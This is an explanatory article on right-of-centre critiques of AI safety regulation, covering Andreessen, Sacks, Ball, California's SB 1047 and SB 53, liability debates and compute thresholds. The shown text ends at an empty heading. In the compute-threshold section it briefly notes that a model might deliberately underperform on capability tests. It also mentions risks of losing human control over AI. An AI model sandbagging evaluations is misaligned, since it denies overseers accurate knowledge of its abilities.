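# The tech right's critique of AI safety regulation

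## Who the critics are and what safety advocates ask for

The tech right's critique of AI safety regulation is a set of arguments against laws that would restrain the development of advanced artificial intelligence. American investors, government officials and policy writers have made these arguments since 2023, when Congress first seriously considered the subject. "Tech right" is a loose name for people who combine support for fast technological progress with right-of-centre politics. Their opponents in the AI safety movement are researchers, advocacy groups, funders and company staff who want public action against catastrophes that AI might cause, such as an engineered pandemic, a crippling cyberattack or a loss of human control over AI systems. Most of the disputed laws concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

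Both camps are divided. Some critics regard dangerous machine intelligence as a fantasy, while others expect superintelligence within ten years. Some safety advocates would settle for published safety plans, and a few want AI development to stop. An argument against one of these positions often doesn't apply to the others, so it matters who is speaking and which law is at issue.

### Three groups of critics

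Venture capitalists have had the most direct access to power. David Sacks, an investor who raised money for Donald Trump among technology donors, became the White House "AI and crypto czar" after the 2024 election. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) also noted his closeness to JD Vance, another former investor. Sacks left that post in March 2026 after using up the days the law allows a temporary government employee, according to DL News' *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down*. He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Taylor (2026) reported in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that nearly all of the council's first 13 members had run large technology companies. Sacks also made the best-known charge against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, when he accused it of stoking fear of AI to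 win rules that shut out rivals.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), supplied this group's premise. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the fear of a murderous AI a category error. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. In his view, it has no goals because it did not evolve to fight for survival, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He added that believers in the danger offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. If he is right, a law aimed at that danger imposes burdens and brings no benefits. But an AI system can do harm without a will to live. It may pursue a badly chosen objective, or a malicious person may direct it, and Andreessen himself lists the second case among AI's risks.

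Collin McCune, who runs a16z's government affairs, advises legislators to regulate the use of AI and leave its development alone. In *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune (2025) proposes holding people who harm others with AI to account, largely under existing consumer-protection, discrimination and security laws. He grants that AI has unique traits and that some legal gaps need closing, but he wants regulators to carry the burden of proof. Much of his case is about cost, because a firm of five people lacks the lawyers and lobbyists that help a large company absorb a new rule. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking law. More than a thousand community banks have closed since it passed, but that figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because small American banks had been disappearing since the 1980s.

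A second group works at free-market think tanks, including the Cato Institute, the R Street Institute, the Abundance Institute and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). Their premise is about law and markets, and would hold even if AI turned out to be very powerful. Adam Thierer of R Street set it out in full for a House working group in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025). He credits America's lead in digital commerce to Congress's restraint in the 1990s, when it declined to solve every hypothetical problem of the internet in advance. He asks lawmakers to regulate what AI systems do in particular sectors, not their inputs. Existing rules against deceptive practices, civil rights law, product recalls and the common law of injury would, in his view, cover most harms, and he cites an AEI article titled "The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists".

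Thierer worried about the number of AI bills. Legislators across the country introduced 743 in 2024 and more than 900 in the first three months of 2025. He proposed that Congress either displace state rules that burden interstate commerce or declare a "learning period", a temporary moratorium on new AI mandates, including federal ones. Congress had taken similar steps when it barred discriminatory taxes on the internet in 1998 and limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight in 2004. The proposal assumes that the lessons will come from tolerable harms. That is a reasonable bet for deepfakes or biased hiring software, but a worse one for an event that kills many people the first time it happens, because most of the remedies Thierer lists apply after an injury.

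Other writers expect AI to transform society but still distrust regulation. Several of them work at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank. The most prominent is Dean Ball, who spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of Trump's AI Action Plan. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose podcast covers AI risk, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. He doubted that a model would turn on humanity of its own accord, but he worried that AI companies could become far richer than everyone else and that most people could have little useful left to do.

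Ball opposes most attempts to govern the technology because "regulation invites path dependency". Nobody yet knows whether AI companies will come to resemble utilities or Standard Oil, or whether openly released models will disperse power or spread danger, so lawmakers acting now have to guess. Institutions and firms then adapt to that guess, and a wrong one may bring about the concentration of power that lawmakers feared. Ball gives the example of future models that may learn new skills on the job. Today's ideas about governance will roughly work if those models learn by keeping a very long record in view, but the risks change in kind if they learn by rewriting their own parameters. Ball does not want the law to commit to either path beforehand.

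He allows exceptions where the problem is well defined. Researchers know that quantum computers could break current encryption and what sort of algorithm would resist them, so he thinks the government was right to set standards early. For AI as a whole, he demands more confidence than he would need for his own investments, because he thinks being 60 or 70 percent sure of a forecast is not enough to justify imposing it on millions of other people.

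Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, raised the objection that a government that waits until it can see the danger clearly may have no time left to build institutions, whereas an early rule gives it practice and something to revise. Ball opposed SB 1047, California's frontier-model bill of 2024. Within about a month of the bill's last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and Ball concluded that serious risks were closer than he had thought. He later supported SB 53, a lighter successor. His argument is therefore about when to regulate, and evidence can change his view of whether that time has come. But this approach leaves uncomfortably little time to act if the technology moves from "too early to regulate" to "too late" in a year or two.

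By 2026 Ball had narrowed his opposition further. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he still rejected almost all AI regulation, including pauses and bans, but backed state management of catastrophic misuse. This is partly because he expects national-security agencies to act anyway once they grasp what frontier models can do, and thinks they may try to monopolise them. He would therefore place private oversight bodies between the government and the developers, to give officials some control but limit it. He thinks libertarians who deny the risks gain only a little time. He remains sceptical about the risk of human extinction. A reply to Representative Don Beyer in the newsletter's comments, evidently by Ball, cites progress in alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and the limits that scattered, private data place on any one system,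 but acknowledges that an AI-designed pathogen is a plausible exception.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the same foundation, had argued similarly in his 2024 *Ninety-five Theses on AI* that one can doubt most AI regulation and still favour oversight of the frontier developers. The disagreement between these writers and the investors grew in 2026. Persuasion's *We Need an AI Regulator* described a "Sacks-Andreessen faction" losing influence as security officials, alarmed by what new models could do to government data, moved towards vetting models before release. The opinion piece argues for regulation, so its account of who was winning deserves some caution.

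### What the advocates want

Many people in the safety movement came to it through effective altruism, a movement founded by Oxford academics in the late 2000s that tries to work out, by rational methods, how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described how its adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, drawn both by AI's promise and by the fear that it could destroy humanity. Trump officials attacked the movement by name in September 2026. But the label is a poor guide to who worries about AI. Forlini also reported a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and few of them can be effective altruists.

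Safety advocates' proposals can be roughly ordered, from least to most, by how much power they give the state over a new model.

The least demanding measure that safety advocates ask for is a transparency law, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but lets them release what they like. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, is the most successful backer of such laws. Some critics also support transparency. In a discussion on the Lawfare podcast after the veto of SB 1047, Ball called openness about safety plans a good idea for the industry in general.

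An audit requirement adds an outside check on whether the developer follows its plan. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has taken up the idea in Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that she was reworking her FRONTIER Act that month to require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build their successors.

Liability works through the courts. The developer needs nobody's approval, but pays if its model contributes to a disaster that it should have prevented. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for AI liability rules in a roadmap that it released after the midterms. Liability has a well-known weakness here, and Ball's essay contains a good illustration of it. Suppose a criminal uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion. Even a judgment that took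 everything would cover 16 percent of the loss. The remaining 84 percent never enters the company's calculations, so the threat of a lawsuit deters least where the harm is greatest. (Holding only the criminal responsible does worse still. Ball's comment on that idea was that he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda.)

Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a model until a public authority approves. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable systems. The Leadership Now Project's roadmap stops just short of licensing. Besides liability, the group wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, but developers would not need permission for every release. Critics often treat the two policies as the same, though the difference is large for a small developer.

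A pause would temporarily stop everyone from developing AI systems above a certain level of capability. The best-known request for one is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published in March 2023. The letter called on all laboratories to suspend, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree.

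Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in *Time* that same month for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no end date. He wrote that states should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre from the air. Andreessen was referring to this proposal when he wrote that his opponents wanted airstrikes and would risk nuclear war. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, objected that Yudkowsky is hardly typical of AI's critics. The objection is fair, because a person can want safety plans published without wanting a ban. Ball, for example, supports publishing the plans and opposes a ban.

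### Regulatory capture, and the Baptists and bootleggers

Critics at every level argue that regulation will end up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to benefit the regulated firms, or some of them, at the public's expense. The classic source is a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who held that industries "as a rule" acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. An otherwise respectful essay on ProMarket criticizes the words "as a rule" as an overclaim.

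Sam Peltzman, another economist in Stigler's tradition, defends a more careful version of the argument, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. A rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hurt competition, even if nobody intended it to. Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can bear that cost more easily than a small innovator can. This version is more useful for AI because it depends on how large a rule's fixed costs are and who pays them, and readers can check both in the text of a bill.

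Bruce Yandle, a former executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such rules win support. His example, which Lee describes in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists wanted the ban because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil, and bootleggers wanted it because it removed their legal competition for a day. The bootleggers might never have got the law passed alone, but the Baptists supplied a reason that politicians could repeat in public. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Yandle wrote that industry and labour want protection from competition, technological change and losses, and that a carefully built regulation can provide it while citizens believe it serves only them.

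Andreessen applied the model to AI in his essay, and again on a podcast that Fortune (2023) reported, but he used Prohibition as the example instead of Sunday closing. In his version, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel protected from start-ups and open-source software. He also claimed that the bootleggers usually win, and that anyone who draws a salary or a grant to warn about AI is probably a bootlegger too.

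Calling a researcher on a grant a bootlegger stretches Yandle's idea badly. His bootlegger gains from what the rule does to competitors. The researcher may have a motive to exaggerate, but a licensing law does not give her a market. The model explains why a coalition forms but cannot show whether the Baptists have their facts right, and Andreessen himself says that identifying the actors is not enough and that their arguments need an answer on the merits. The model also fits his own side. A firm that invests in AI start-ups gains when a costly rule fails, and it too has sincere allies, who care about liberty or growth. To support a charge of capture, a critic has to show that a particular rule would raise rivals' costs more than those of the firm that supports it.

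### From the Senate hearing to the midterms

A different Congress will now hear these arguments. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, and by the start of December Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the result is weak evidence of support for any particular proposal for AI safety regulation. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* put high prices, the war with Iran and worries about corruption at the centre of the election, and being angry about a local data centre doesn't imply a view on audits. Trump, who keeps his veto until January 2029, promised on election day to use it.

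The main events up to that point were these:

- 16 May 2023: Altman proposes licences for the most capable AI systems at a Senate hearing.
- 6 June 2023: Andreessen publishes *Why AI Will Save the World*.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that makes developers report their largest training runs.
- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
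- 5 December 2024: Trump names Sacks as AI and crypto czar.
- 23 January 2025: Trump, having revoked Biden's order, signs one to remove barriers to AI development.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 26 March 2026: Sacks announces that he is leaving the czar's post.
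- 2026: The Trump administration turns towards vetting frontier models before release.
- September 2026: Trump officials campaign against effective altruism.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win the House and the Senate.

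## California's SB 1047 and liability for misuse of a model

In 2024, critics and safety advocates argued over a detailed bill, SB 1047. Wiener introduced it in February, the state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May, and both houses approved a heavily amended text at the end of August. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August, so a claim about the bill can be accurate for only some versions.

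Most of the argument was about whether a company should be held responsible if someone else uses its model to cause a catastrophe, and how careful the company must have been to avoid blame.

### What the bill required

As Wiener first wrote it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered, regardless of training cost, any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that became a separate dispute. It also covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained on that scale in 2024.

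Before training such a model, a developer had to consider whether it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability or coming close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later changes by other people. The bill called this a "positive safety determination". A capability was hazardous if it could help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also included $500 million of damage through criminal conduct by a model acting on its own, and threats of similar severity. In each case, the harm had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model.

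Under the bill, a developer that could rule out hazardous capabilities before training a model had to certify this, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The developer was then exempt from most of the other duties. A developer that couldn't rule them out could still train the model, but had to guard it against theft, be able to shut it down, follow official guidance and write a safety plan. It then had to test the trained model. If the tests still didn't rule out a hazardous capability, the developer could release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

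The division would have reviewed certifications, issued standards, charged fees and advised the state's attorney general, but developers would not have needed its approval to train or release a model. The attorney general could have sued for up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. A court could have ordered a developer to delete a model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat.

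The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the safety determination and gave all covered developers the same duties. It covered a new model only if the training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took over responsibility for the result if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3×10^25 operations. From 2027, state officials could change the operation thresholds. They could adjust the dollar thresholds only for inflation.

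Before training, the bill required a developer to secure the model, build the ability to shut it down, and publish a redacted safety plan. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. The definition of critical harm kept the original categories but added mass casualties to the cyberattack and autonomous-crime cases. The developer had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. After release, it had to undergo an audit and sign a statement of compliance every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

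A nine-member Board of Frontier Models replaced the division. The board, with one seat for the open-source community and one for industry, would have approved the updated thresholds, the rules for auditors and the state's safety guidance. The June version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), came closer to requiring a licence. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before releasing a model. The final bill still required an audit, but no longer made release conditional on a certificate.

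The amendments changed enforcement the most. The 10 and 30 percent penalties now depended on the cost of the computing power and applied only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, in addition to damages. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) called this the most significant amendment, said that Anthropic had requested it, and concluded that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the bill lists injunctions separately, without that condition. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who supported the bill, likewise wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the state could still ask a court to make a careless developer fix a problem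 or stop.

### The case against the bill

Dean Ball's basic objection to SB 1047 was that the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot control what people do with it. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, a note published on the blog Marginal Revolution in April 2024, he argued that the bill made developers guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capabilities. He thought nobody could honestly guarantee that about a tool with countless uses, and that it was hard even to define what it means to "use" a model for a crime. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had first had to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

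He still objected to the bill after the August amendments. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he imagined a similar bill in 1984, when Apple launched the Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers liable for any major harm anyone did with a computer. He wrote that the computing industry would be worse today as a result, and that supporters of SB 1047 knew it. He argued that software had flourished because people could release it without permission and because open-source developers could disclaim liability for what others did with their code. He considered the bill only "a light attack" on those freedoms, but he wanted strong evidence before the state attacked them at all.

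Ball expected the new state body to lack expertise and to come under pressure from lawyers, teachers, doctors and public employees whose work AI threatened. He objected that the bill demanded compliance with safety standards that didn't yet exist, which would leave officials to make them up. He also argued that liability would make it difficult, perhaps impossible, to release the most capable future models openly.

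The case from a16z was broader. The firm had advised regulating only the use of AI, and Anjney Midha, a partner there, took this to its limit in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, saying there should be "zero liability at the model layer" (Midha 2024). Like McCune, he thought complex rules favour big companies. He added that these companies would bend the bill's vague definitions to their advantage, while start-ups would have to move elsewhere. He was especially worried about open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and alter. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI built on it. Start-ups in turn build on the models that Meta and Mistral release. Midha compared the bill to blaming a carmaker for every accident in a car that its driver had modified.

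Both comparisons describe a harsher law than the one that passed. A developer that took reasonable care would have complied with the final bill even if a criminal later used its model to cause serious harm. Midha's alternative would have given developers less responsibility than other businesses already bear. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) cites the existing California rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and carmakers are not exempt from that rule.

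Ball's comparison also assumes that a frontier model adds about as much to a criminal's powers as a computer did in 1984, which is the main point in dispute. He acknowledged that AI might prove to be nothing like the computer. He wrote that if models became dangerous enough and a company was willing to release them openly anyway, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to respond, but he didn't believe this had happened yet.

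### Proof, prison, kill switches and start-ups

Much of the campaign against the bill relied on claims about its text. Two days before the veto, Brookings examined four of these claims and called them misrepresentations, though it was less sure about one. The bill's successive versions support most of Brookings's account.

Midha said that developers would have to prove that their models couldn't possibly be used for the listed harms, and a group of Caltech researchers called the required level of confidence "virtually impossible". But when the Caltech letter appeared, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Ball's word "guarantee", from April, was more accurate, because the early drafts offered a developer lighter duties only if it could rule out even the possibility that its model might come close to a hazardous capability.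 A developer that couldn't do so could still train the model under safeguards, and the March version forgave a good-faith mistake if the developer reported it promptly and stopped operating the model. No version required developers to prove that a model was safe before releasing it. In August the legislature settled on "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of accident law, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk.

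The start-up incubator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", which was false of every version of the bill. The early drafts did contain a penalty of perjury, but perjury in California requires stating as true something one knows to be false, so a developer that honestly misjudged its model would not have committed it. A more modest worry was that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. The August amendments removed that risk by replacing the criminal penalty with a civil one.

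The critics had a better case on the kill switch. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, said that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Brookings replied that earlier versions had "unambiguously" limited the duty to models under the developer's control, but the introduced text was less clear. It referred to computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without specifying which person. An amendment in June limited the duty for derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but left the words "a covered model" with no such limit. The Assembly committee was confident that downloaded models would contain no kill switch, and that was probably the intention, but a cautious lawyer could have read the June text as Li did. In August the legislature added the missing words, which fixed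 the problem for open-source developers. The change did nothing for public safety because, as Zvi pointed out, nobody can shut down an open model if that ever becomes necessary.

The most common claim was that the bill would burden small developers. Li worried about "budding coders and entrepreneurs", and Midha about start-ups and academics, but almost none of them would have reached the bill's threshold of $100 million in computing power for a single model. Midha said the threshold was too vague because it was unclear whether it included researchers' salaries or data purchases. The bill counts only the cost of computing power. His interviewer claimed that a Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have fallen under the bill. At a billion operations a second, roughly that computer's speed, a machine would need about three billion years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

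Midha also argued that better algorithms would soon let smaller models match the ones the bill covered, so that it would spread to many more developers. This was a fair objection to the bill as introduced, which also covered models with similar performance and set no minimum cost. It doesn't apply to a fixed computation threshold, because a more efficient model needs fewer operations and so falls below it. Cheaper computing could have brought more developers over the threshold, but the June text already excluded models that cost less than $100 million to train. Another a16z claim, that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", was also misleading. Until August the bill did set its fine-tuning threshold in operations alone, but that many operations would have cost around $30 million at the price implied by the bill's main threshold.

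### Fine-tuning and open weights

Other objections remained after the amendments, and some people who favoured the bill shared one of them. In June the Assembly committee recommended the bill as a strong framework, but its analysis noted that the original developer would remain responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computation as the original training. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, while OpenAI said that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, about one 65-millionth as many. A developer could therefore test a model carefully and release it, and someone else could then make it dangerous at trivial expense.

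The final version of SB 1047 left liability for misuse largely in place. A developer had to test for the risks of later modification and take reasonable care to prevent them. A company that keeps its weights private can manage this because it controls who may fine-tune the model and can cut off a customer, but a company that publishes its weights has no such control. Brookings reported that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and accepted that a jury might find it unreasonable to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

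The bill also voided contract terms that waived a developer's liability under it or shifted that liability to users. Ball considered such disclaimers essential to open-source software. He had hoped that a good safety plan would largely settle whether a developer was liable, as he thought Anthropic had proposed. The final text made the plan's quality "relevant but not conclusive", and he feared that juries would hold developers responsible for any catastrophe, however careful they had been.

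Zvi and Brookings replied that developers already owed reasonable care under existing law, so the bill mainly spelled out what that meant. They were probably right about the basic duty, but the bill also gave the attorney general a clear right to sue and required a published plan that could be used as evidence. Ball also overstated the reach of the definitions. He wrote that a critical harm included "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack, which almost any model could be tricked into doing. In the bill, the instructions counted only if the attack caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count.

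Read literally, the final bill may not even have covered cheap fine-tuning, the case everyone was arguing about. According to Zvi's summary, the original developer was responsible for any fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. But the bill's definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost *more* than $10 million. This looks like a drafting error. A court might not have applied the definition literally, since the bill required judges to construe it liberally and the original model remained covered in any case.

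Ball's objection about open weights therefore holds, but more narrowly than his comparison with 1984 suggests. The bill did not forbid open release or affect existing open models, but it did expose future developers of dangerous open models to a risk they could not manage after release. Whether that is a defect depends on how dangerous the model is, because the bill was meant to discourage the open release of models that could help a novice kill thousands of people.

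### The complaint that liability was too weak

Some supporters thought the bill was too lenient on developers. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (first published by Lawfare, republished by the Institute for Law and AI), Weil (2024) wanted strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution.

Gabriel Weil argued for strict liability on the grounds that nobody knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe. If the law punishes only a failure to take known precautions, a developer has little reason to look for better ones. After a disaster, the state would struggle to prove that a safety plan had been inadequate if no one had thought of a better plan at the time. Courts already impose strict liability on activities such as blasting and crop dusting, which are uncommon and remain highly dangerous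 even when everyone takes care. Weil thought they should treat training a model capable of $500 million of damage the same way.

Weil also objected to penalties based on the cost of training, because a cheap model may be more dangerous than an expensive one. He preferred punitive damages that reflected the size of the catastrophe a developer had risked, so that a near miss would be expensive. He wanted developers of hazardous models to buy liability insurance, which would make more money available to victims and force a reckless company to persuade an insurer to cover it before it released anything. He was writing in May, and the August amendments took the bill further from what he wanted.

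Weil answered the charge that strict liability would stifle innovation by arguing that a model whose benefits exceed its harms should still be profitable. This argument is strongest for a company that sells access to its model and collects a good share of the benefits. The developer of an open model collects little of the benefit but would still pay for all the harm, so strict liability could stop the release of an open model that did more good than harm. Weil accepted that even the existing bill might substantially inhibit open-source AI, but thought the risks justified that effect.

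### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

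Newsom's point about small models was correct. State officials could not have lowered the $100 million minimum, so the bill would not have covered a cheap model built for biology, however dangerous it was. But a16z had argued nearly the opposite, and a law that met Newsom's objection would have covered many more developers. His point about high-risk settings was closer to the tech right's advice to regulate uses. That approach suits bank lending or medical diagnosis better than catastrophic misuse, because the same model may summarise one person's email and help another plan an attack. Ball had argued that developers couldn't vouch for their models because the models were so general. For the same reason, the setting in which a company deploys a model is little guide to what a criminal will do with it.

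In vetoing the bill, Newsom did not mention start-ups, open-source software or prison. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a dangerous gamble in a statement that Wiener's office published. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the governor announced the same day that he had enlisted leading AI experts to help the state. He signed SB 53 a year later.

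## Training compute as the legal trigger

SB 1047 applied only to models trained with more than a set number of operations, and most laws and bills aimed at frontier AI since 2023 have used a similar threshold. These thresholds measure training compute, the total arithmetic that computers perform while a model learns. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps such as one multiplication. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Critics on the tech right say it is the wrong thing to measure, and some AI researchers outside that group agree.

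### Estimating the number

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns by predicting text one token at a time. For every token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A good estimate of training compute is therefore:

6 × parameters × training tokens

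Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, an open model it released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the usual American threshold of 10^26.

An outsider can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year, and longer in practice because no chip runs at full speed all the time. A cloud company can notice a customer using that much computing power without seeing the customer's data or model design.

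### What the lines trigger

| Line (FLOP) | Law or bill | Duties above the line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Same reports as for general models above 10^26 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act (2024) | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | In force |
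| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110 | Tell the government about training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| 10^26 and $100 million of computing | California's SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plan, reasonable care, yearly audit, means of shutdown | Newsom vetoed it |
| 10^26 | Responsible Advanced AI Act, a 2024 draft by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group | Safety plan, and a permit before training or release | Remained a proposal |
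| 10^26, with more duties above $500 million of revenue | California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force |
| 10^26 and $500 million of revenue | New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act also uses 10^26.

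The European and American thresholds differ because their drafters had different models in mind. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler found that the European threshold already covered a handful of models, including GPT-4. The American threshold, which was meant for the next generation of models, probably covered none.

The duties that compute thresholds trigger vary much more than the thresholds themselves. Under SB 53, a developer above the threshold has to write and publish documentation. Under the Responsible Advanced AI Act, it would have needed a permit before it started training. Other proposals went further. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a moratorium on training above 10^24 FLOP, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using compute thresholds to trigger a pause. The second paper argues that regulators should control compute, the one ingredient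 they can count, because tests for dangerous abilities can't find failures that nobody has thought of.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly for the milder purpose, as an "initial filter" that picks out the few models worth a closer look and leaves other developers alone. They think a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and test the model, and the required safeguards should then depend on the results. They accept some precautions before the results are in, such as security against theft, if the developer can drop them once the model is shown to be harmless. They add that most AI rules, including those on discrimination, privacy and copyright, shouldn't depend on compute.

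*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an Institute for Law & AI article with Heim, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, similarly describes the compute threshold as a filter and a trigger for scrutiny, and calls for a mechanism to update it.

European law already uses thresholds this way in other fields. A website with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it poses to society, although reaching that number does not in itself make it dangerous. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The company can try to show that its model does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

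A law could use tests for dangerous abilities as its trigger instead of training compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that a model's capabilities are a better guide to risk than its training compute. But nobody can test a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler also point out that a developer can choose the tests it expects to do well on, and that a model might deliberately underperform. A trigger based on tests would also give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

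Dean Ball accepts part of this defence. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he called Biden's threshold "a plausible first draft" because its aim was to get four large companies talking to the government. He objects to using compute thresholds for anything more lasting or expensive.

### Compute and danger

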